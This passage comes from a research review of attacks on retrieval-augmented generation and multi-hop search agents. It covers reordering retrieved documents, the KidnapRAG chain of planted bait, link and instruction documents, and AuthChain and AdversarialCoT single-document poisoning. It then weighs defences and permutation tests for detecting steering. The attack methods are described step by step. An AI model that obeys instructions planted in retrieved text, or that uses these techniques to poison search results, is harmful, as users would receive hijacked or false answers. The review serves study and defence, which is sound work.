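Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, swapped the order of documents directly. They used 22 questions about Covid-19 treatments and 27 about other health treatments, each with documents that experts had labelled helpful or harmful. They added hostile documents that language models had written to promote the wrong conclusion. They then gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document paired with one harmful or hostile document, in both orders, using up to ten pairs per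 question in each condition. A second model classified whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus.

The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed for three of the conditions. The wording of the general health questions here already leaned towards the right answer.

| Hostile document | Questions | Alone | Helpful document first | Helpful document second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
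| Written from scratch | General health | 1.7 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| Modelled on real harmful documents | General health | 7.4 | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| Modelled on real harmful documents | Covid-19 | 54.9 | 68.3 | 76.7 |

Content clearly mattered more than order. Adding the helpful document raised the result by 13 to 43 points, while swapping the two documents changed it by 6 to 8 points. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that order has minimal impact, since the confidence intervals mostly overlap. That may be slightly too strong, because the helpful document helped more in second place in all three cases, and comparing the same pairs in both orders would detect smaller effects than separate intervals can. Some changes may also have cancelled each other out.

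Other parts of the study show that content can have a large effect. When GPT-4.1 was given a single document and neutrally worded general health questions, it agreed with the consensus 98.2% of the time if the document was helpful and 4.4% if it was hostile and written from scratch. With eight helpful passages out of ten, agreement often reached 100%. With eight hostile passages written from scratch and two helpful ones, it fell to 4.35% on general health questions, even when the questions were worded favourably. However, the larger group always came first in these sets of ten, so the mix and the order changed together.

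Amirshahi and colleagues also let an ordinary reranker choose the ten passages. It filled more than nine out of ten places with hostile text, and agreement on neutral general health questions fell to 13.0%, compared with 88.9% when GPT-4.1 had no documents. This was partly because about 77% of the documents available for those questions were hostile, but the reranker increased that share.

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) separates the effect of selection from that of order more strictly. The models chose between a remote-first and a hybrid working policy. Evidence selected to favour the office changed 34 of 50 decisions by Llama 3.2-3B from remote-first to hybrid. Presenting the same items in two different orders shifted the decisions by only 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gemma 4-e4b chose hybrid every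 time, regardless of selection or order.

Neither study used multi-hop questions. Two contradictory health documents don't form a chain, so reversing their order can't break one. An order-only attack on the lamp question might therefore be stronger than these results suggest, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The untested attack

No published experiment appears to have fixed the documents for a multi-hop question, chosen a wrong answer in advance, and measured how often reordering alone produces that answer. In the Stable-RAG study, Zhang and colleagues call errors caused by reordering "permutation-induced hallucinations", but their study included no attacker or target answer. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) defines the result of retrieval as a set of documents. Because a set has no order, this definition cannot represent an attack that only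 rearranges the documents.

The closest experiment, in *Ranked by Position* (2026), is on recommendations. A language model ranks a fixed list of items, and the attacker controls only the order in which they enter the prompt. The attacker tries a limited number of orders and keeps the one that gives a chosen item its best rank. Across 24 combinations of model and subject area, models whose rankings changed more under ordinary reordering were also easier to attack. This is the best evidence so far that models more sensitive to accidental changes in order are also easier to steer deliberately. However, moving an item up a list is easier than producing one particular wrong answer, because every place gained counts as progress.

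*The Power of Order* (2026) attacks question answering over tables by rearranging only their rows and columns. A table with 10 rows and 5 columns has about 435 million arrangements. Finding the worst one directly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, so the paper proposes a different search method. As in *PEARL*, the aim is to make the answers worse, not to produce a particular answer.

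For multi-hop questions, the share of orders that yield the attacker's chosen answer, *f*, is unknown. It can't be inferred from the gap of 10 to 26 points between the best and worst orders, because any wrong answer lowers the score, and one bad order in 24 is enough to lower the worst case. An experiment could estimate *f* by running each question with its documents in a few hundred random orders and counting how often each wrong answer appears. It would also need repeated runs on one unchanged order to measure how often the same wrong answer appears by chance.

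## Planted documents that lead a search agent from hop to hop

The attacks described so far act on a single batch of documents, retrieved before the model starts to answer. A search agent retrieves several times, using what it has read to write each new query, until it decides it can answer. In ReAct, a common design, the model alternates between writing a short thought, running a search and reading the results.

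Searching in steps suits multi-hop questions. On the lamp question, an agent can search for the maker and find Brandt in document A, search for Brandt's founder and find Ida Sorel in B, then search for Sorel's birthplace. A search on the original wording would probably rank document C low, but C is easy to find once the query contains Sorel's name.

But each query now depends on what the agent has already read. If the agent accepts from document X that Keller is the maker, its next query will be about Keller's founder. The retriever will return Y, and B and C may never appear. Order therefore also includes the sequence in which the agent retrieves documents, because an early document can determine which ones come later. Xu and colleagues point out that a retrieved passage can also affect when the agent stops searching.

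In principle, this lets an order-only attack affect later searches too. Someone who moves X ahead of A in the first results changes no text, but if the agent then searches for Keller, it will read different documents from that point on. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The loop also gives the agent chances to recover, so an attack that succeeds on one retrieval can still fail over the whole search.

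### From bait to final instruction

*KidnapRAG*, published in July 2026, describes an attack built around this loop. The attacker can act only by publishing documents, but can see the agent's queries and intermediate reasoning, which several commercial services display. The attack works in four steps.

1. The attacker asks the target question and notes the queries the agent writes.
2. For each query, the attacker publishes bait documents designed to rank highly. They cast doubt on the subject of the question and direct the agent to search for something invented.
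3. No genuine document mentions the invented subject, so that search leads to the attacker's own documents. Up to four link documents follow, each prompting the query that retrieves the next.
4. The last document supplies the response the attacker wants.

Only the bait depends on the question. The attacker writes the other documents once and reuses them.

The planted documents contain commands as well as false claims, so the attack is partly a prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document as an instruction. In the main tests, the last document's command was to answer with a harmful phrase, which the paper omits, and in a second set it was to answer with a database command. Neither is a plausible answer to a question about films or birthplaces, so the results show that planted documents can take over a search, but not that they can lead an agent to a believable wrong answer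 such as "Austria".

### Success with and without the sequence

The tests used 100 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, with two models in ReAct and two in WebThinker, a framework designed for reasoning models. The collections ranged from 48,315 documents for MuSiQue to 5.2 million for HotpotQA. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's response appeared in the final output.

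Seven rival attacks targeted the same response without using a chain of searches. They had the same number of planted documents per observed query and the same help in ranking highly. Another test merged the bait, link and final documents into one. Each cell gives the success rates, in percent, for the chain, the merged document and the strongest rival, in that order.

| Agent | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
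| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39 / 12 / 35 | 66 / 41 / 61 | 54 / 22 / 53 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64 / 19 / 16 | 78 / 37 / 21 | 62 / 23 / 18 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51 / 6 / 4 | 57 / 25 / 18 | 46 / 8 / 8 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23 / 5 / 9 | 53 / 17 / 7 | 39 / 8 / 10 |

For three of the four agents, the chain beat every rival by a statistically significant margin of 14 to 57 points. For Qwen in ReAct, it led an attack based on a false notice that the original task is already complete by only 1 to 5 points, and no difference was significant. The paper's main results table omits that rival, which makes the chain's lead on Qwen look larger. When the target was the database command, one rival did slightly better than the chain for Qwen on HotpotQA, 42% to 39%.

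The figures also slightly overstate how well the chain works, because the paper tried five chain lengths and reports the best for each combination. QwQ's success rate on HotpotQA was 19% with no link documents, 51% with three and 31% with four. Some of the rival attacks were also given a target that didn't suit them. PoisonedRAG, for example, plants text that supports a wrong answer, and it is hard to write evidence for a harmful phrase that has nothing to do with the question. Its success rates of 0% to 10% here are therefore weak evidence of how often it could make an agent answer "Austria".

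The most direct test of sequence was merging the documents, which kept their content but lowered the attack's success in all twelve combinations, by 18 to 45 points. This is good evidence that spreading the attack over several searches matters. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, because the chain also exposes the agent to more planted text, and the experiment didn't deliver the same documents in a different sequence. Reordering them would be difficult because each document is meant to appear only after the previous one has changed the query.

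Removing the last document isolates the damage done by the detour. The attacker's response then never appeared, but Qwen in ReAct still answered only 24% of HotpotQA questions correctly, down from 68% with no attack, and Llama fell from 75% to 18%. The WebThinker agents lost much less, dropping from 71% to 61% with QwQ and from 68% to 60% with DeepSeek. They evidently returned to the original question more often when the chain did not end with an instruction to stop.

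Hiding the agent's reasoning and queries from the attacker helped only partly. The attack against WebThinker still succeeded 30% to 38% of the time with QwQ and 23% to 33% with DeepSeek.

### Defences at each step

*KidnapRAG* tested three defences, applying each every time the agent retrieved. Sandwich repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. RAGDefender filters out suspicious documents before the model reads them. The table gives the chain's success rate on HotpotQA in percent.

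| Agent | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39 | 28 | 28 | 47 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64 | 66 | 22 | 40 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51 | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23 | 14 | 20 | 4 |

No defence worked for every agent. RAGDefender nearly restored QwQ's accuracy on HotpotQA (67%, compared with 71% before the attack), but the attack succeeded more often against Qwen with RAGDefender than without it. Results for the same agent also varied between datasets. With RAGDefender, the attack's success rate against Llama fell from 62% to 1% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only from 78% to 74% on MuSiQue.

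The paper also tested OpenAI's moderation tool on the agents' reasoning up to the retrieval of the last document. On HotpotQA, the tool flagged none of the ReAct runs under the chained attack, compared with 77% to 100% under the rival attacks. While the agent is only searching for an invented subject, its reasoning contains little harmful content for the tool to detect. None of these defences changed the order of the documents.

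### A whole false chain in one document

Other attacks put all the false reasoning in one document, so they don't need a sequence. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack designed with multi-hop questions in mind. A language model extracts the entities in the question and the relations between them, then writes a document that covers every link and ends in the attacker's answer. It adds signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. For the lamp question, the document would cover the maker, the founder and a birthplace in Austria.

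The target systems retrieved once and read the top five documents. On 100 HotpotQA questions, AuthChain's average success rate across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, was 87.0%. The false chain without the signs of authority averaged 72.5%, and a single PoisonedRAG document averaged 59.5%. These attacks promoted a wrong answer to the question, which is closer to the lamp example than promoting a harmful phrase.

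AuthChain's success doesn't appear to depend on the order of the documents. Its links are all in one text, so shuffling the five documents can't separate the links or reverse their order. That text's position in the list might still matter, but the experiments varied only the mix of documents. In a related test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, false documents with signs of authority succeeded 60.9% of the time when half the documents were correct and 45.3% when three-quarters were.

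Genuine documents were also more effective when they contained the full chain in one text. When half the documents were false, rewriting the genuine supporting documents this way raised accuracy from 79.6% to 88.1%. So models seem to favour a document that links all the hops, whether it is genuine or false.

In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also plant one document per question, but they write it to resemble the target model's own reasoning. The attacker reads the model's reasoning and answer, revises the document, and repeats this for up to three rounds. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the revisions raised the attack's success rate from 47% to 80% against Qwen3 and from 39% to 71% against GLM4.5. Here too, the system retrieved only once, taking five documents.

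Order has a role within this document because the revisions can rearrange its evidence, emphasis and transitions. Song and colleagues didn't measure the separate effect of this rearranging, nor did they vary the order of the five documents.

| Attack | Planted documents | Order in time | Order within one batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *KidnapRAG* | Bait, links and a final document, in several versions | Needed for most of its success | Not tested |
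| AuthChain | One | No role, as there is one retrieval | Not tested; the chain stays whole in any order |
| *AdversarialCoT* | One | No role, as there is one retrieval | Not tested; the attacker can reorder evidence inside the document |

The success rates of the chained and single-document attacks aren't comparable, because the systems, targets and models differed. A useful experiment would be to run AuthChain against the ReAct and WebThinker agents with ordinary wrong answers as targets. If AuthChain did well against them, an attacker would have little reason to build a chain of documents.

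### Searches that drift without an attacker

Agents can also go off track when no one has planted misleading documents. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, call this search drift. In one of their examples, the question is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, whose wife was Helen Pitts Douglass. An agent might instead settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. Following Keller in the lamp example would be the same mistake.

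When an agent gives a wrong answer without having found a required passage, either no query would have made the retriever return that passage or the agent never wrote one that would. The record of the search looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Wei and colleagues kept the retriever and the collection fixed and changed only how the agent chose its queries. If a missing passage then turned up, the retriever must have been able to return it all along, but if it stayed missing, the cause was still unknown because an untried query might have found it.

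The modified agent keeps a list of open sub-questions. The model drafts the list after a first retrieval, and each later search is for one open item. The agent answers when no item is open or its search budget runs out. Simple rules outside the model keep the model from dropping an open item without a stated reason. The table compares the agent with and without the list on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using GPT-4o-mini and two retrievers.

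| Result | MiniLM retriever, without → with the list | Qwen3 retriever, without → with the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 551 → 533 | 577 → 572 |
| Classed as lacking a required passage | 382 → 234 | 383 → 274 |
| Classed as reasoning errors | 9% → 26% of wrong answers | 8% → 21% |
| Classed as abstentions | 7% → 13% of wrong answers | 12% → 17% |

The list cut errors classed as missing evidence by more than a quarter with both retrievers, but total errors hardly fell. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty moved from finding evidence to judging whether there was enough of it.

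Part of that shift comes from how the errors were labelled. If the agent with the list marked a sub-question as answered too early, the mistake counted as a reasoning error even when a passage was missing. The agent without the list never marks anything as answered, so most of its equivalent mistakes counted as missing evidence. With the MiniLM retriever, reasoning errors rose from about 50 to about 139. If that whole increase came from the difference in labelling, the drop in missing-evidence errors would shrink from 148 to about 60. The paper acknowledges the problem but doesn't estimate its size. It also reports 50.2% accuracy with the list, which would mean 498 wrong answers rather than 533.

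The 2WikiMultihopQA results are better evidence that the list helps, because accuracy with the MiniLM retriever rose from 59.8% to 74.3% while the agent retrieved about the same amount of text.

For anyone trying to detect attacks, the 382 failures without the list matter more than the improvement. Even with no attacker, an ordinary agent gave a wrong answer and missed required evidence on 38% of questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack and an attack always produced this pattern, about 382 of every 1,000 questions would show the pattern, and only one of those would be under attack. Seeing the pattern would therefore raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.26%, which makes it weak evidence of steering, at least on questions this hard.

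The subject of the detour is a more useful clue, because ordinary drift would rarely lead an agent from a question about a lamp to a search for an invented text. But an attacker could avoid this sign by planting a false claim that Keller makes the lamp now. The remaining facts that lead to Austria are true and already in the collection, so the search would look like a common mistake.

A list of open sub-questions might partly protect against bait, because "who makes the Orla lamp?" would stay on the list during the detour. But the model also crosses items off, so a persuasive planted document could lead it to remove that question before it is answered. Wei and colleagues didn't test the list against an attacker.

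### Why shuffling a later batch comes too late

Shuffling the retrieved documents should mostly fail against an attack that steers the agent through its next query, because of how the search loop works, though it seems a natural response to any attack that depends on order. This is a reasoned argument rather than a finding, since none of these studies tested shuffling against such an attack.

1. The agent's first query is about the lamp's maker. The retriever returns a batch that includes both document A and the bait.
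2. The agent reads the batch and writes its second query. If the bait works, that query is about the attacker's invented subject.
3. The retriever returns the documents that best match the second query, which are the attacker's.
4. Shuffling this second batch changes the order of its documents but not which documents are in it. If all five are planted, all 120 orders contain only planted text.
5. B and C have not been retrieved, so no order of the collected documents can supply the founder or her birthplace.

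The same limit applies to defences that read each document separately, because they too can work only with what the agent has retrieved.

Shuffling could help earlier, before the agent writes its next query, while genuine and planted documents are still in the same batch. Some evidence suggests that the top position matters at this point. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single plausible false article at the top of the search results made the accuracy of six frontier models collapse. The models searched little further, although they had unrestricted access to true sources.

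Suppose a bait document derails the agent only when it comes first, and the attacker can always get it there. Shuffling the five retrieved documents would reduce the chance of derailment at that step from 100% to 20%. But the attacker can plant bait for every query the agent is likely to write. Over three genuine searches, the chance that bait derails at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%.

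In the attack as tested, shuffling might make no difference even at the first query. *KidnapRAG* planted five documents for each observed query, and WebThinker read the top five results, so the bait could fill the whole first batch. Limiting how many near-identical documents can enter a batch would probably help more, because it would leave room for document A.

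## Reordering as a test for steering

Shuffling documents can come too late to protect an agent's next search, but it could still help detect steering. A system could answer a question, answer it again with the same documents in other orders, and treat a changed answer as a sign of steering. The usefulness of this test depends on how often answers change when nobody is steering them. An audit called FACET-PROBE measured this on recent models.

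### Flip rates in 18 models

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, ran the audit from 4 to 25 May 2026 on 18 models that accept both text and images. Six were commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and twelve were open. The audit reorders five kinds of input, such as answer options and images, and two of the five involve multi-hop questions. The evidence-order test uses questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and gives the model three to six passages as a flat list. The document-rank test uses questions from HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of multi-hop questions for retrieval systems, and gives the model two to six whole documents as a ranked list. Each dataset supplied 171 to 200 questions.

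Each model answered every question six times, with the order drawn at random for each run. Let *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>6</sub> be the six answers after removing trivial differences of format. Then

flip = 1 if the six answers are not all the same, and 0 if they are;

flip rate = number of questions with flip = 1, divided by the number of questions.

Five answers of "Malta" and one of "Austria" count as a flip, just like three of each. The table gives flip rates in percent.

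| Model | Evidence order | Document-rank order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B (small, open) | 72 | 41 |
| Average of all 18 models | 41 | 26 |

All 18 models changed some answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average rate of changed answers across the five kinds of input, 13.4%. More capable models generally changed fewer answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and the rate of change, although the capability estimates came from the same runs as the changed answers. Models from the same company could differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 33% of questions in the document-rank test, three times the rate of the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

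Some of these flips are probably changes between guesses, because Paruchuri and colleagues kept questions whose passages didn't contain enough evidence for an answer. Others may be changes in wording, since the comparison was between short strings. But they tried only six of the 720 possible orders of six passages, and more orders could only raise the rate.

Differing definitions of flip rate also make papers difficult to compare. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the share of reorderings that change the original choice. If one reordering out of 20 changes the answer to a question, that formula gives 5% for the question, while FACET-PROBE counts the whole question as flipped. A model with little preference for particular positions can still have a high flip rate. In a multiple-choice audit, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a measure of a Llama model's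 position bias fell from 5.56 under one way of asking to 0.81 under another, but its flip rate stayed at 53% to 55%.

No published audit of document order seems to cover the frontier models released since May 2026. A later audit, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), tests how order affects models that must find the majority label among up to 2,000 items in one prompt, which is a different task from linking retrieved documents.

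### Repeating the same order

A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes the model pick its most likely token each time, but answers from commercial services may still vary slightly. The OpenAI and Anthropic services in the audit didn't accept a temperature setting.

Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran a same-order control. They gave the model the original order six times, calculated a flip rate in the same way, and subtracted it:

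order excess = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six runs of one order.

Both rates are measured over six runs, so answers have the same number of opportunities to flip by chance. If answers flip for 20% of questions when the order changes and 11% when it doesn't, the excess is 9 percentage points. The excess doesn't show which flips the order caused, and it can be negative when chance variation is large.

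The main control covered only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, at temperature zero, and included no multi-hop questions. The closest test used MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions, with retrieved passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 20% of questions when the order changed and on 11% when it stayed the same. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 21% and 15%. Each model therefore flipped more than half as often without reordering as with it.

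In an appendix, the excess for document rank is 2.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.2 for Flash at temperature zero, and 0.8 for both at higher temperatures. For evidence order, it is about 5 points at temperature zero and 1.3 at higher temperatures. If these figures cover the same questions as the main results, order accounts for less than a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8% flip rate on document rank.

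The role of chance in the Claude and GPT figures is less clear. In a separate check, Paruchuri and colleagues ran each order three times. The three answers disagreed in 28.7% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Taking the majority answer for each order changed the overall flip rates by at most 4 points, which suggests that chance doesn't dominate them. But GPT-5.5's 26% on document rank could still include a good deal of chance variation, and only a full same-order control on those questions would show how much.

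Some of this variation comes from how servers process requests, and people who run their own models can remove it. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that restarting a server and sending the same requests again changed 3.01% of extracted answers. Sending the requests in a different order, with each prompt unchanged, raised this to 3.57%. Both fell to zero with batch-invariant computation, which keeps the other requests a server is processing from affecting a request's result.

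### Stated confidence and attempted remedies

A system could save work by testing only the answers about which the model is unsure, but stated confidence is a poor guide to flips. Paruchuri and colleagues gave seven models MedXpertQA evidence one passage at a time and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each of three passages. They defined the mismatch as

flip rate − (1 − confidence after the third passage).

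A model whose answer flips on 30% of questions, with a stated confidence of 0.95, has a mismatch of 25 points. The measured mismatches ranged from 8.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

The definition probably makes the models look more overconfident than they are, because it compares confidence in one answer with a flip rate across six. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 and each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right. It would still give at least one wrong answer in six runs on about 26% of questions, a mismatch of about 21 points. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the inflation in the actual results must be smaller. Even so, a confident answer isn't a good reason to skip the test.

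The remedy in the audit that needs the least computation is to ask each question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagree. On the text tests where this could be measured, it caught 47% to 80% of the flips found with six runs. Across 26 combinations of model, input type and dataset, accuracy on the remaining answers was 64.8%, compared with 62.9% for single answers, but about a fifth of answers were withheld. A majority vote over three runs also scored 64.8%. Always choosing the best of the six orders, which requires knowing the correct answer, would have scored only 67.4%.

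Changes to the prompt did not reliably reduce flips. Having the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA from 30% to 18% but raised Flash's from 26% to 30%. Adding a step to reconcile several passes brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate back up to 29%. A short disclaimer about order raised flip rates by an average of 2 points across five models. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced its flip rate on MedXpertQA from 41% to 28% but made no difference on easier exam questions.

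These prompt tests used only 50 or 100 questions each, so differences of several points could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's starting flip rate on MedXpertQA was 30% in these tests and 20% in the same-order control. The tests of rewriting and of longer reasoning also didn't include multi-hop questions. None of the remedies is a reliable way to reduce ordinary flips before using flips to detect steering.

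### How often an alarm would be right

A flip shows that an answer is sensitive to order, even if nobody chose the order deliberately. To illustrate what this means for an alarm, we assume that an attacker steers 1% of 10,000 questions and that 90% of the steered questions flip. For the other 9,900 questions, we use the measured evidence-order flip rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

| | 13% of other questions flip | 24% of other questions flip |
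| --- | --- | --- |
| Steered questions that flip | 90 | 90 |
| Other questions that flip | 1,287 | 2,376 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6.5% | 3.6% |

Even if every steered question flipped, the share of alarms that are right would rise only to 7.2%. That share depends much more on how common steering is. With the 13% flip rate, alarms would be right 43% of the time if an attacker steered one question in ten, but only 0.7% of the time if the attacker steered one in 1,000.

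Under the original assumptions, half the alarms would be right only if fewer than 1% of ordinary questions flipped. Removing all chance variation wouldn't be enough, because if only Gemini 3.1 Pro's document-rank excess of 2.4 points remained, about 27% of alarms would be right.

Flip rates also depend on what users ask. Paruchuri and colleagues had two Gemini models choose among software tools, and reordered the tools' descriptions. No choices flipped in 200 cases where the query clearly fitted one tool, but both models flipped more than half the time on a harder set. A threshold that works well for simple questions could therefore produce many false alarms on hard ones.

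The alarm could still be useful for choosing which answers to check more closely. At the 13% rate, 1,377 of the 10,000 questions would need checking, including 90 of the 100 steered ones. Among the questions that didn't flip, about 0.12% would be steered, but that figure is only this low if most steered questions flip.

Reordering is more informative about whole models than about single questions. *Ranked by Position* found that order-only attacks were less successful against recommenders that were more stable under random shuffling, with a correlation of −0.974, or −0.776 after allowing for differences between subject areas. A developer could use this test to choose a less vulnerable model, but it can't show whether an attacker has interfered with a particular query.

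### How rare is the delivered answer?

A flip counts any disagreement among the orders. A sharper test uses the order that actually reached the model, called the delivered order here, and asks whether its answer is unusual. The system runs the same documents in *K* random orders and counts how many, *r*, repeat the delivered order's answer. It then calculates

*p* = (*r* + 1)/(*K* + 1).

Both counts include the delivered order, which is why the formula has two ones. Suppose the delivered order gives "Austria" and the system tries 19 random orders. If none of them gives "Austria", *p* is 1/20, or 0.05. If two do, *p* is 3/20, or 0.15. A small *p* suggests that the answer depended on an unusual order. The test doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

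This is a permutation test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the same reasoning to check whether a model has trained on a benchmark. A model trained on the benchmark in its published order tends to assign that order a higher probability than shuffled versions. The reasoning relies on exchangeability, which means that the data's joint distribution is the same in any order (*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, 2024). For retrieved documents, the null hypothesis (the assumption being tested) is that the delivered order is a random draw like the other *K*.

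With *K* extra runs, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*K* + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 extra runs and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Grouping the orders by hidden state, as Zhang and colleagues do, wouldn't reduce the number of prompts to process.

The formula also needs care when a question produces many different answers. If all 20 orders give different answers, each answer has *p* = 0.05, although none is more unusual than the rest. The formula works as an ordinary *p*-value if the suspicious answer is fixed in advance, for example because a company is watching for answers that promote a certain product. Otherwise, it is safer to count all the orders whose answers are at least as rare as the delivered one. In this example, that gives *p* = 20/20 = 1, so the test raises no alarm.

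The system should also run the delivered order several times to check for chance variation. If "Austria" appears in all six repeats and in none of the 19 random orders, the order is a plausible cause. If it appears in only one of the six repeats, the first answer was probably due to chance.

### Relevance ranking is not a random order

Almost any retrieval system ranks documents by relevance, so the delivered order isn't random and the null hypothesis is false even without an attacker. An answer that rarely appears when the documents are reordered may only mean that the ranking works.

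Suppose a model answers the lamp question with "Malta" only when document A comes first and document C comes last, as in 6 of the 120 possible orders (5%). If a reranker that nobody has manipulated produces one of these six, there is a 38% chance that none of 19 random orders gives the same answer. The test would then give *p* = 0.05 and wrongly flag a correct answer as steered. A system that was better at finding helpful orders would cause more of these false positives.

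*Ranked by Position* avoided this problem by inserting the relevant items at random places, so that position held no information about relevance. A retrieval system could make the null hypothesis true in a similar way by shuffling the documents before it answers, but this would also destroy the attacker's order and leave nothing to test.

One way around the problem is to calibrate the test on questions known to be clean. For example, if 1% of those questions have a *p* below 0.02, then 0.02 is the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, even if the formula gives a different one. This threshold is reliable only if new questions resemble those used for calibration.

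The system could also check the order itself by having a separate, trusted copy of the retriever and reranker rank the same documents, then comparing the two lists. This would expose a compromised reranker without running the language model again. It wouldn't expose a website owner who worded a page to raise its rank, because the trusted copy would rank that page highly too.

### What shuffling can expose

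If the model always gives the same answer to the same order, and a share *f* of all orders give the steered answer, then *K* independent random shuffles all give it with probability *f*<sup>*K*</sup>. For example, if half of the orders give "Austria", six shuffles all give it with probability 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%.

This is the chance that the attack causes no flip. The permutation test is harder to satisfy because it requires the steered answer to be rare. The table compares the two at a threshold of *p* = 0.05, ignoring the problem of honest rankings.

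| Share of orders giving the steered answer | No flip in 6 shuffles | *p* ≤ 0.05 with 19 shuffles | *p* ≤ 0.05 with 99 shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | almost 0% | 83% | 99.7% |
| 5% | almost 0% | 38% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.006% | 1.4% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 1.6% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 53% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Steering is easy to detect when few orders produce the attacker's answer, and those orders also take the attacker longest to find. When about 20% to 50% of orders produce it, the attacker is almost certain to find one that does, but the permutation test rarely detects the steering, so these attacks look like ordinary order sensitivity. Extra shuffles don't help much because they only confirm that the answer isn't rare.

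Neither test can detect steering that works in every order. An attacker who only rearranges documents can't choose *f*, which depends on the model, the question and the documents. An attacker who plants text can raise *f*, as with *ObliInjection*'s text, which is designed to work in any order, or AuthChain's single-document chain. For attacks like these, the assumed 90% flip rate among steered questions would be far too high.

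Some evidence suggests that poisoned answers are even steadier than clean ones. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions from 2WikiMultihopQA with five retrieved documents, two of which were replaced with planted ones in the poisoned version. Over ten runs with random sampling, the poisoned prompts produced more similar answers than the clean prompts, and the model assigned those answers higher probabilities. The runs didn't change the document order, so this is only indirect evidence about shuffling. If the pattern holds when the order changes, a detector that treats changed answers as suspicious would rate poisoned questions as safer than clean ones.

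### Published detectors

No published detector of poisoned or steered documents seems to rely on reordering them. The closest is a check for disagreement between orders, which Khan and P (2026) tested in *Antares-Smaug* on Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several named options. Their attacks hid a sentence in the text to make the model choose a particular option. The check flagged 46% to 51% of attacks. It also flagged 18% of clean inputs, although Khan and P had set the threshold to flag only 5%.

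If 1% of inputs were attacks, fewer than 3% of this check's alarms would be correct. The rise from 5% to 18% also illustrates the weakness of calibrating on known clean cases. Khan and P set their thresholds on some groups of options, then tested them on an unfamiliar group and on other languages.

Another of their checks worked much better against injected sentences. It deletes the names of the options and measures how far the model's answer shifts. Its AUC was 0.95, meaning a random attacked input had a 95% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a random clean one. Against attacks that only altered characters, for example by inserting invisible ones, the AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing. A comparable check for retrieved documents would have to change something the attack depends on, and most planted documents don't depend on order to work.

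Several defences rerun the model without shuffling the documents. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) tests one that generates three responses to the same query and looks for inconsistent reasoning. The defence prevented roughly 10% of attacks on two datasets and was ineffective on a third. *RAGuard* (2026) answers once with all the documents and then again with each one removed in turn. On the lamp question, this could expose document X if removing it changed "Austria" to "Malta". But removing A, B or C from a genuine chain could also change a correct answer, so multi-hop questions would make it harder to distinguish a planted document from a necessary one.

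*GuardRAG* (2026) examines the documents instead of the answers. It groups the documents by meaning and removes suspicious groups, because planted documents tend to resemble one another. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. This method can't detect an order-only attack, in which every document is genuine, and it has less evidence to use when an attacker plants only one document.

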